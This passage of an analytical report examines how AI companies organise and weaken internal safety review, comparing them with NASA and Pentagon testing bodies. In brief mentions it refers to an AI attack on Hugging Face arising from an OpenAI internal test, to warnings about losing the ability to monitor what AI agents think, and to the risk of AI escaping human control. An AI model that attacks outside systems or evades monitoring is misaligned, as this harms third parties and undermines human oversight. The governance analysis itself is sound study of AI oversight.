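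The second move came that April, when Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in the memo *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also consolidated model-building in DeepMind and had Google's product divisions get their models from there. DeepMind's safety review thus became a shared function for much of Google, and a weakness it missed could reach many products.

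Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes part of that review. At major milestones, a group outside the model-development team ran what Google calls assurance evaluations. The group kept the test data from the developers and gave them only general findings, so that they could not train the model to pass. DeepMind also had a Responsibility and Safety Council, a group of senior staff that reviewed projects against Google's principles. A product division still had to meet Google's launch requirements for AI features, which Pichai said the company was standardising.

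The third move took people out of DeepMind. In August 2026 its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day control and became its chair. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run DeepMind and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, but neither Pichai's message nor Hassabis's names anyone in charge of safety. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), some DeepMind employees saw the changes as a further loss of the lab's independence.

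Later that month, news came out that Google would transfer DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says some staff feared they would lose touch with Gemini's developers and so fail to ask the right research questions. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

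Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of its models and products. In 2024, the reason it gave was closeness to the people who build the models. Either reason could be sound, but a team of 90 cannot work closely with everyone, and Google has not explained why its priority changed.

Google's specific promises are more useful than its general one. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports assurances from Helen King, who led responsibility work at DeepMind, that the team would keep its remit, its access to DeepMind, its computing power, its headcount and its ability to publish. These correspond to scope, infrastructure, budget and publication in the list of ownership rights, but they do not include stop power. They are also an owner's promises to its own staff, which Google can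 withdraw more easily than a contract with an outsider.

### Meta automates its reviewers

Meta created a Responsible AI team in 2019 and broke it up in November 2023. The Information reported that most members went to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said that it was still investing in safe and responsible AI and that the people it had moved would continue to support that work across the company.

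Meta's risk reviewers assessed new features for privacy risks and other social harms, and developers needed their approval before release. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision listing the conditions for launch. The team then checks for itself that it has met them.

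Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people on new and complicated ones. But the documents NPR saw showed the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. That October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told employees that automated checks had reduced the need for those jobs.

The 2023 break-up attracted attention because a team with "responsible" in its name disappeared. The later change probably did more to weaken reviewers' power to stop products, since they cannot block a product that never reaches them. How much it weakened that power depends on how well the questionnaire separates low-risk products from the rest, and product teams have a reason to describe their own work as low-risk.

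### OpenAI closes three teams, then merges safety with research

By December 2023, OpenAI had divided much of its safety work between two teams, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. Safety Systems tried to prevent misuse of current models, and Superalignment studied how to keep future, far more capable models safe. OpenAI had promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned, and said it was integrating the members more deeply into its research. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

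OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more powerful AI, closed in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage was later the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and reassigned its seven employees. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone.

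Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the events of July 2026 as the latest in a long series of departures and closures. But the closed teams did different kinds of work. Superalignment did research, AGI Readiness gave advice, and mission alignment promoted the company's mission. None of them was OpenAI's main team for testing models before release, so outsiders can infer little from their closure about how much testing took place.

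The July change did affect the people responsible for releases. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, announced his departure, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, attributed the change to a faster rate of model training and much shorter release cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen said publicly that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

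Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said a manager had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

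OpenAI denied this. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI is keeping the details private, so outsiders cannot check either account. Whichever is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to outside evaluators. However, OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators the following month.

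In each of the following cases, the owner was the company's own management.

| Function | Clients | Stop power | What changed | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Product designers | None reported | Closed, 2023 | Product groups are now accountable |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Projects across Google | None over Bard | Most staff moved to trust and safety, 2024 | The work will be stronger |
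| Google Research, responsible-AI teams | Model and product groups | Unclear | Moved to DeepMind, 2024 | Closer to where models are built |
| DeepMind, AI responsibility | Gemini's developers and the products using it | Unclear | Moved to global affairs, 2026 | Brings responsibility teams together |
| Meta, Responsible AI | AI projects across Meta | None reported | Broken up, 2023 | Investment continues |
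| Meta, risk review | Product teams across Meta | Yes, by approving launches | Largely automated, from 2025 | People still handle complex cases |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | OpenAI's long-term research | None reported | Closed, 2024 | Members join other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Senior management | None, gave advice | Closed, 2024 | Supported its head's decision to leave |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | The whole company | None reported | Closed, 2026 | Routine reorganisation |
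| OpenAI, Safety Systems | Model and product teams | Advises, while leaders decide | Placed under research and safety, 2026 | An earlier role in launch decisions |

### Who runs safety in late 2026

At OpenAI, Glaese runs both research and safety teams. A separate head of preparedness, hired earlier in 2026, works on severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a dangerous model and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide with oversight from a board committee. David Robinson, who led the safety systems transparency team, also left in October 2026. Kommersant reports that he blamed the company's culture and its unsafe approach to development.

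Google has split the work between the responsibility team, which is in global affairs, and DeepMind's remaining safety researchers, who work in a laboratory led by Kavukcuoglu. It is unclear which of the two now staffs the Responsibility and Safety Council. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI writes the rules and the AI Red Team tests products. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, headed the office in 2025.

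The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve decisions on training and releasing models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer that month. He therefore shared the power to stop training or a release while helping to lead the research it applied to, a combination similar to Glaese's at OpenAI. Like Google's testers, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, was in a policy division when Fortune described it in September 2025.

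Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have disclosed less. xAI's 2025 risk management framework called for "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers but did not set out a central safety team. In February 2026 The Verge quoted an anonymous former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI, but that one opinion does not establish who tests the company's models.

Each of these positions has a conflict of interest. A research chief wants to release the model their research produced. A policy chief has to persuade governments that the company's models are safe, and may not welcome a finding that they are not. Internal auditors often also report to the board because of such conflicts.

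### What would show that the work got weaker

A reorganisation changes who gives orders, but the work may get better, get worse or stay the same. The effect of OpenAI's reorganisation is hard to isolate because, according to Chen, the company merged its teams in response to faster model releases. If its testers now spend fewer days on each model, the cause could be the merger or the faster schedule. To separate the two, someone would have to compare testing before and after the merger, and preferably make the same comparison at a company that sped up its releases without reorganising.

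The choice of measure matters too. Suppose a team ran 40 tests on 20 releases in the year before a reorganisation and 60 tests on 40 releases in the year after. The company could truthfully announce 50% more testing, even though the average fell from 2 tests per release to 1.5. Staff numbers can mislead in the same way unless the company also reports the number of products and the share of people who work on safety full time.

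Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given its Superalignment team anything close to the promised fifth of its computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. This happened while the team still had its leaders, its name and an official mandate.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess new models, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The report came more than a year before OpenAI put safety under research, so the organisation chart alone would not have shown the change.

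Counts of completed work are rarer. Google's 500 reviews in 2023 would make a good baseline, but it has published no comparable figure for the period after the team moved. Microsoft's paper gives a running total of operations, but not the time spent on each or the share of weaknesses that product groups fixed. Google's promises about the team it moved in 2026 are unusually easy to check, at least from inside the company. A year after the move, the team's members will know whether there are still about 90 of them, whether their computing allocation has kept pace with the models, and how long they wait for access to a new version of Gemini.

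Delayed releases are the hardest sign to interpret. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests. This shows that safety concerns could delay a launch at that time. A year without delays could mean that the testers had lost influence, or that they had joined the work early enough to find problems before anyone set a launch date, as Chen hopes they will. An outsider could tell which only by knowing how often testers asked for a delay and how often management refused. That information rarely comes out, and it did in the case of the Bard review because employees spoke to a newspaper.

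## Does a separate safety function lose touch with the teams it serves?

When Google moved its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, some staff feared losing contact with the people who build Gemini. This danger is different from capture, because a safety function can be free of pressure from anyone and still do little good if its testers know too little about the systems or its clients ignore the testers. The theory of formal and real authority predicts that an independent function will lose some information, but it doesn't predict how much, or whether good design can prevent the loss. NASA and the Pentagon's weapons-testing office both have long records that bear on these questions.

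### How the distance grows

Suppose Company A gives its twelve testers their own building, head and promotion ladder to protect them from product managers. Little changes at first, since the testers still know the systems and the people. Within a year, the engineers have replaced much of the software the testers had learned. Much of what matters about the new version, such as which monitoring alert everyone ignores, is tacit knowledge that people pick up by working together and rarely write down. Promotion now depends on what other testers think, so spending a month with a product team does little for a tester's career.

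The testers also stop hearing about plans informally, and they learn of a new product when it is nearly finished. A flaw found that late costs more to repair, and the engineers have already promised a delivery date. The Pentagon has a similar problem. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon require testers to take part in planning how it acquires weapons. The department accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

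Testers who arrive late may also produce results that the teams don't need. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) reports that the organisations that work with ships in service do not consistently help plan the Navy's tests, so the Navy misses chances to make the tests more relevant. At Company A, the testers might report that a model fails 14% of standard tasks, when the engineers need to know which of two filters to switch on.

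Engineers who cannot use the separate unit's reports will build their own checks. These will be quick and well informed, but the product team will control them, which is the arrangement the company wanted to leave behind. The separate unit then gets fewer requests and sees less of the systems, so it knows even less about them when it does its next evaluation.

### Shuttle safety staff before the Columbia accident

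The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA programmes such as the shuttle bought safety services from safety offices at the agency's regional centres. A programme's budget therefore affected how much safety work it could buy, and the experts who oversaw the programmes depended on them for their livelihoods. After the Challenger accident in 1986, an official commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety work in the centres still relied on budgets outside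 the new office. In 1990 Congress's auditors called for central funding, but NASA had still not introduced it by Columbia's final flight.

The safety staff also depended on the programme for information because they could not do detailed analyses themselves. In meetings, they could either approve the programme engineers' conclusions or argue with people who nearly always knew more. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at once. He ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, so he had to give an independent opinion of his own work.

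During Columbia's flight, the engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove that the crew was in danger without the images that might have shown it. They relied instead on a tool called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater could model reliably. The people using it had recently taken over from a more experienced group in California and did not ask that group for help. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent.

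NASA's safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for money, yet the board also found that safety engineering was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the shuttle's design. Depending on the programme had not kept the safety staff well informed. This weakens one argument for keeping an AI safety team under product management, that the team will at least know what is going on.

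### What the board asked for

The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle. It would set technical standards and alone grant waivers, or permission to fly with something that does not meet a standard. It would also analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

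Waivers mattered because the shuttle flew with so many. NASA tracked 4,222 hazards that could each destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and had issued waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

Power over waivers may also prevent some of the estrangement at Company A, because a programme that needs a waiver has to explain its design to whoever can grant one. An adviser would have to persuade the programme to listen.

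The board had seen independence succeed elsewhere. In Naval Reactors, which runs nuclear propulsion for the US Navy, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, not just a separate safety office. Senior headquarters staff rotate through field posts to stay familiar with the work. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, verifies rockets for the Air Force. Its engineers are involved from the time the Air Force is setting requirements until after the flight, and they have their own laboratories and analysts.

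Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The figures come from the corporation's own briefing, and the two groups of launches may have differed in other ways. The board also chose its examples for their good safety records, so it could not say how many organisations with the same design had done badly. Still, the examples are evidence that an independent team can know its clients' systems well if it joins early and can do its own analysis.

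### The NASA Engineering and Safety Center

In 2003 NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), which Universe Today's *NASA Creates an Independent Safety Centre* described as a division of 250 people. NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions About the NESC* explains that the NESC gets its money through the Office of the Chief Engineer, not from the programmes it reviews. Its managers work at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, but its experts are spread across all ten NASA centres. A review board of about 35 people votes on major decisions and records any dissent. The programmes remain responsible for their own safety.

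For each problem, the NESC assembles a small team of specialists. In NASA's *A Look Back*, five founding members recall that the approach was unpopular at first. Programmes did not want to lend their best people, even though the posts were limited to five years. Shuttle staff doubted that an outsider could understand the vehicle quickly enough to help, until an NESC expert on power and electronics gave them useful answers to a major problem. People who left the NESC for other jobs at NASA later brought it requests.

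Tim Wilson, then the NESC's director, said it had become more collaborative over its first 15 years, which made programmes more likely to act on its recommendations. Collaboration could also tempt reviewers to soften a finding. As a partial safeguard, the NESC can take a disagreement to the Chief Engineer and ultimately to NASA's Administrator. But Michael Gilbert, another founding member, said it does not have the final say. NASA had therefore provided the expertise and central funding that the board found missing, but not the power over waivers that the board wanted a technical authority to have.

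The NESC had completed more than 850 assessments by its fifteenth year. *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center* (Gilbert, 2016) describes a shift from urgent shuttle problems to the design and testing of new spacecraft, where reviewers have to consider the whole system. Both facts suggest that programmes found the NESC useful, but the number of assessments does not show how many decisions they changed, and the favourable account comes from people who built the organisation.

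Later reviews found that NASA's problems extended beyond the shuttle program and continued after it ended. In its response to the Columbia report, NASA treated the weak authority and independence of safety staff as an agency-wide problem. In June 2024, thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. The astronauts had planned to stay about eight days but returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX craft. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that NASA gave the incident the same classification as the Columbia accident.

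Investigators of Starliner's problems found leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns as well as hardware failures, according to NASA. NASA wanted two companies that could carry crews to the space station, and Aerospace America reports that this at times outweighed concerns about Starliner's technical problems. By then, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) had existed for more than twenty years. An expert centre with direct access to senior leaders may keep them better informed without changing their priorities.

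### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that malfunctioned in war or failed in testing. The office oversees operational testing across the armed services. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that these tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and the law requires a public version of any report that contains restricted information. No safety team inside an AI company has comparable legal protection. But DOT&E is still part of the Department of Defense, and in 2025 the Secretary cut most of its staff.

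The services buy the weapons, so they bear the cost of extra tests and the embarrassment of late deliveries. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar complaint on behalf of the whole department, writing in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of the office's work was redundant and hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

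GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian positions before and after the order.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

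Other counts of the original workforce differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put it at 82 civilians, while Breaking Defense reported 126 positions, 106 of them filled. All three sources report that the order left 30.

The list of weapons programmes under the office's oversight also shrank, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, because the department had cancelled or merged some and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The office had about 3.0 programmes per position before the cuts, 5.8 just after them and 3.8 in January 2026. This ratio is only a rough measure of workload, since some positions are managerial or administrative, but it suggests that the average workload has fallen partway back to its earlier level.

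Expertise has recovered unevenly. The land warfare group still had only 5 of its former 19 positions in January. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The order also stopped work under a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that stored the office's test data, which disrupted access to the data for about two months. The law let the director report to Congress, but the Secretary could still interrupt the director's access to needed information.

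The office also lost standing. Its senior civilian deputies had dealt with military leaders on more equal terms, and GAO found that eliminating those posts affected how relevant the services considered the office, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Some staff fear that the services will now avoid tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the oversight list in February 2026, although Congress had provided $10.6 million to expand their oversight.

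Most of the evidence of harm comes from the office's own staff, who have reason to defend it. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented flaws, but identified no weapon that had failed because of the cuts. It also found that the changes streamlined some processes. The letter's signatories, all critics of the cuts, wrote that as of May 2026 the department had provided no analysis to justify them. They also complained that the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, which suggests that the original statute did not protect the office well enough.

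### How cultures diverge in AI work

People within the same organisation may also disagree about what a safety review is for. Gilbert recalled an early NESC assessment in which engineers from human and robotic spaceflight argued intensely over a possible failure on the shuttle. Many of them realised only then how differently the two groups thought about risk.

AI companies combine groups that have little in common. A researcher may see a strange test result as the start of a six-month project, while a release manager needs to know by Friday whether to delay a launch. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained about this conflict from the research side.

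The way a safety function presents its findings can widen the gap between it and the teams it serves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without estimating their probability. Managers therefore find it hard to use when choosing between safeguards or setting a limit on acceptable risk. Even a correct warning of this kind may leave a release manager unsure what to do.

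Security specialists and researchers also share information differently. Security specialists tell as few people as possible about an unrepaired flaw, because attackers could exploit it. Researchers want to publish so that others can check their results, and because publications build careers. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed was partly about what information could be shared. Strict secrecy cuts safety staff off from outside experts, but engineers who expect to see their mistakes in a paper may tell the testers less.

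Work on long-term harms and work on present harms take up the same staff's time. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and leave out job losses and algorithmic bias. That is a sensible limit for a paper, but a shared function with the same limit would be little help to a client whose chatbot is giving bad advice to distressed users today. The methods also differ, because some security teams estimate how often an attack happens and how much each one costs, but nobody has a record of past losses from an AI system escaping human control to use for a similar estimate. Google's responsibility team covered both weapons risks and the psychological effects of chatbots, so its managers had to rank very different dangers.

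These accounts describe individual disputes, and some come from people who had just left or lost their jobs, so we cannot tell from them how common such conflicts are. A safety function's distance from the teams it serves may also do more harm in AI than at NASA. Jackson and colleagues point out that aerospace engineers can specify many of the ways a system might fail, but the possible failures of general-purpose AI are not bounded in this way. Shuttle reviewers could start from a list of critical parts, whereas AI testers rely more on developers to notice odd behaviour and mention it.

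### Measuring the drift

A shared function could check whether it is losing touch with its clients by tracking the share of its findings they act on, a record most testing teams could keep. For example, it could measure the percentage of reported flaws that clients repair within three months. A low share at one client may mean that the findings do not suit its systems or that it does not want to pay for repairs, and reading the rejected findings should help to tell which. Testers can inflate the figure by reporting only flaws that are easy to repair, so they should count severe flaws separately. If a client accepts a risk instead of repairing the flaw, the decision needs an expiry date so that it does not go unreviewed for years, as some of the shuttle's waivers did.

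Another record is the time from the client's request to the result, including any wait before testing begins. A three-week wait may be fine for a company that releases one model a year, but not for one that updates its product every two weeks. If the owner typically waits 5 days and the client waits 19, the function is probably putting its owner first, unless the client's tests are harder.

The function can also record who starts each test. If a client requested 30 of the function's 60 tests last year and 9 of 60 this year, while releasing more products, it may have given up on the function and built its own checks. A function that runs only the tests clients request has a different problem, because it never checks what they would prefer it not to check. The right share of client-requested tests varies between functions, so changes in that share are more useful to track than its level.

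Blind re-scoring can reveal whether the testers judge everyone by the same standard, which none of these records can show. An outside rater receives the evidence from past cases, without the company names or the function's original ratings, and decides which cases are severe. Here is an invented example with 20 cases from the owner and 20 from a client.

| Cases rated severe | Owner | Client |
|---|---|---|
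| By the function | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| By the outside rater | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Function minus rater | −25 points | 0 points |

The function's ratings make the owner's systems look twice as safe as the client's, but the outside rater finds them almost equally risky. The outside rater's scores differ by only 5 points, compared with 30 in the function's ratings, and the other 25 points are due to the function's leniency towards the owner.

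That conclusion requires both sides to have the same evidence. If the testers knew about a safeguard in the owner's systems that was missing from the rater's file, their lower ratings could be right. The difference could also be due to chance in a sample this small. Suppose the function is more lenient than the rater in all five of the owner's cases on which they disagree. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would be 1 in 16. With ten disagreements, it would be 1 in 512, so re-scoring more cases is worthwhile before accusing anyone.

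The client's matching totals may also hide errors. The function and the rater each called 12 cases severe, but they may have agreed on only 8. If so, and if the rater is right, the function missed 4 severe cases and raised 4 false alarms. Errors in both directions can cancel out in the totals. They suggest that the testers don't understand the client's systems, whereas errors that all favour the owner suggest capture.

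A rater can judge only the cases in the file, so re-scoring would miss an uneven split of testing time, such as the 90 days and 10 days in the earlier example. To catch that, someone has to compare the days spent on each company or have a second team test the same system from the beginning.

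## What happens when two linked organisations share one safety board or committee?

A company may need to judge the same AI models as its investor or parent, and OpenAI has shared a safety body with both. It set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, a major investor that builds products on OpenAI's models. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees the company. Microsoft and OpenAI had no common superior to settle disagreements, whereas the Foundation can replace the company's directors.

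### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the joint board in a policy document for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its processes in 2021, before any law or public commitment required them to. A review had four main parts:

1. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before its use in a product.
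2. Teams drew on both companies' methods to record the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The record could include attacks by red teams and tests by outsiders.
3. The board reviewed this material, and its remit included finding out what the model could do.
4. Microsoft then carried out a separate review of its own product, where it could add safeguards such as content filters.

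The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft's account doesn't name the members or specify how capable a model had to be before the board reviewed it. Outsiders also can't tell how many seats each company had or what happened if the two sides disagreed.

Microsoft also ran the Bing search engine and owned the supercomputers on which OpenAI developed its models. It could release a model to Bing's users without any action by the board, so the board's authority over Bing depended on whether Microsoft was willing to wait.

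### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, months before the model's public release in March 2023. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Microsoft ran the test without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, against OpenAI's advice and without the users' knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

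Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, at first told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

Microsoft has confirmed which model it used, but the claims about the missing clearance and OpenAI's advice still rest on The New Yorker's reporting, as summarised by Madhyamam. It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew what. According to the summary, OpenAI advised against the test, yet nobody told its leadership about the deployment at the time. These could both be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if the leaders knew about the proposal but not that Microsoft had acted on it.

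The board's rules also may not have clearly covered a trial of this kind. They applied to a first release or a use in a product, and showing GPT-4's answers to real search users looks like use in a product. But product teams often treat a small live trial as an experiment that comes before deployment. If the rules allowed that reading, they had a contractual gap of the kind Grossman and Hart described, and Microsoft made the decision because it controlled Bing. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't settle this, because the review could have happened after the India test and before the public release.

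When Microsoft published its account in October 2023, the board was still operating and the company expected the process to change. Microsoft and OpenAI have since changed other parts of their relationship. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that in April 2026 they scrapped terms that would have ended an exclusivity clause once OpenAI reached human-level AI. So the 2023 account may be a poor guide to how they review models now.

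### The Foundation's committee

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California spent months reviewing it. Both agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the committee's position:

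- It belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees how the company manages safety and security when it develops and deploys models.
- It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all meetings of that board and its committees. The chair also receives the information that the company's directors regularly get.
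- OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters. If they defied the committee, the Foundation could remove them. California can take disputes over the undertakings to court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

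The explicit power to halt covers releases but not training runs or internal tests, and the July attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test. The approval right may cover these activities, because the committee's remit includes model development as well as deployment. But as of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract or explained what it counted as a safety and security decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of the restructuring by staff of two advocacy groups, called on the company to disclose the wording.

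### Shared directors and borrowed staff

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The undertakings required a second such director within a year, and Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. His appointment did not automatically put him on the committee. Because the committee consists of Foundation directors, at least one member must also sit on the company's board if it has three or more members.

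Shared directors hear about the company's plans early, which reduces the loss of information that Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts for an independent overseer. But they also have to judge whether to delay products whose commercial success is partly their responsibility. The undertakings include the rule about shareholders' interests and yearly training on directors' duties, which are meant to address this conflict. However, the company's own chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are significant customers of OpenAI.

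The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must supply the people, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. That is a strong right, but nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the company's board. Any staff the company lends to the Foundation would presumably remain company employees, and might have the same difficulty as the NASA safety staff whose budgets depended on the shuttle programme.

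Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, testified in 2026 that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the Foundation makes grants. Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see oversight as the Foundation's job. But Taylor was answering a question about who employs safety researchers, so he may not have had the safety committee in mind.

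### Delays, pauses and a shelved model

The clearest evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

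This is more than most of the internal teams described earlier can show. But according to Not For Private Gain, Kolter did not publicly say which models were delayed, why, or for how long. A lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee had asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

The Hugging Face incident tested a different part of its job. Not For Private Gain pieced together the weeks before the attack, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

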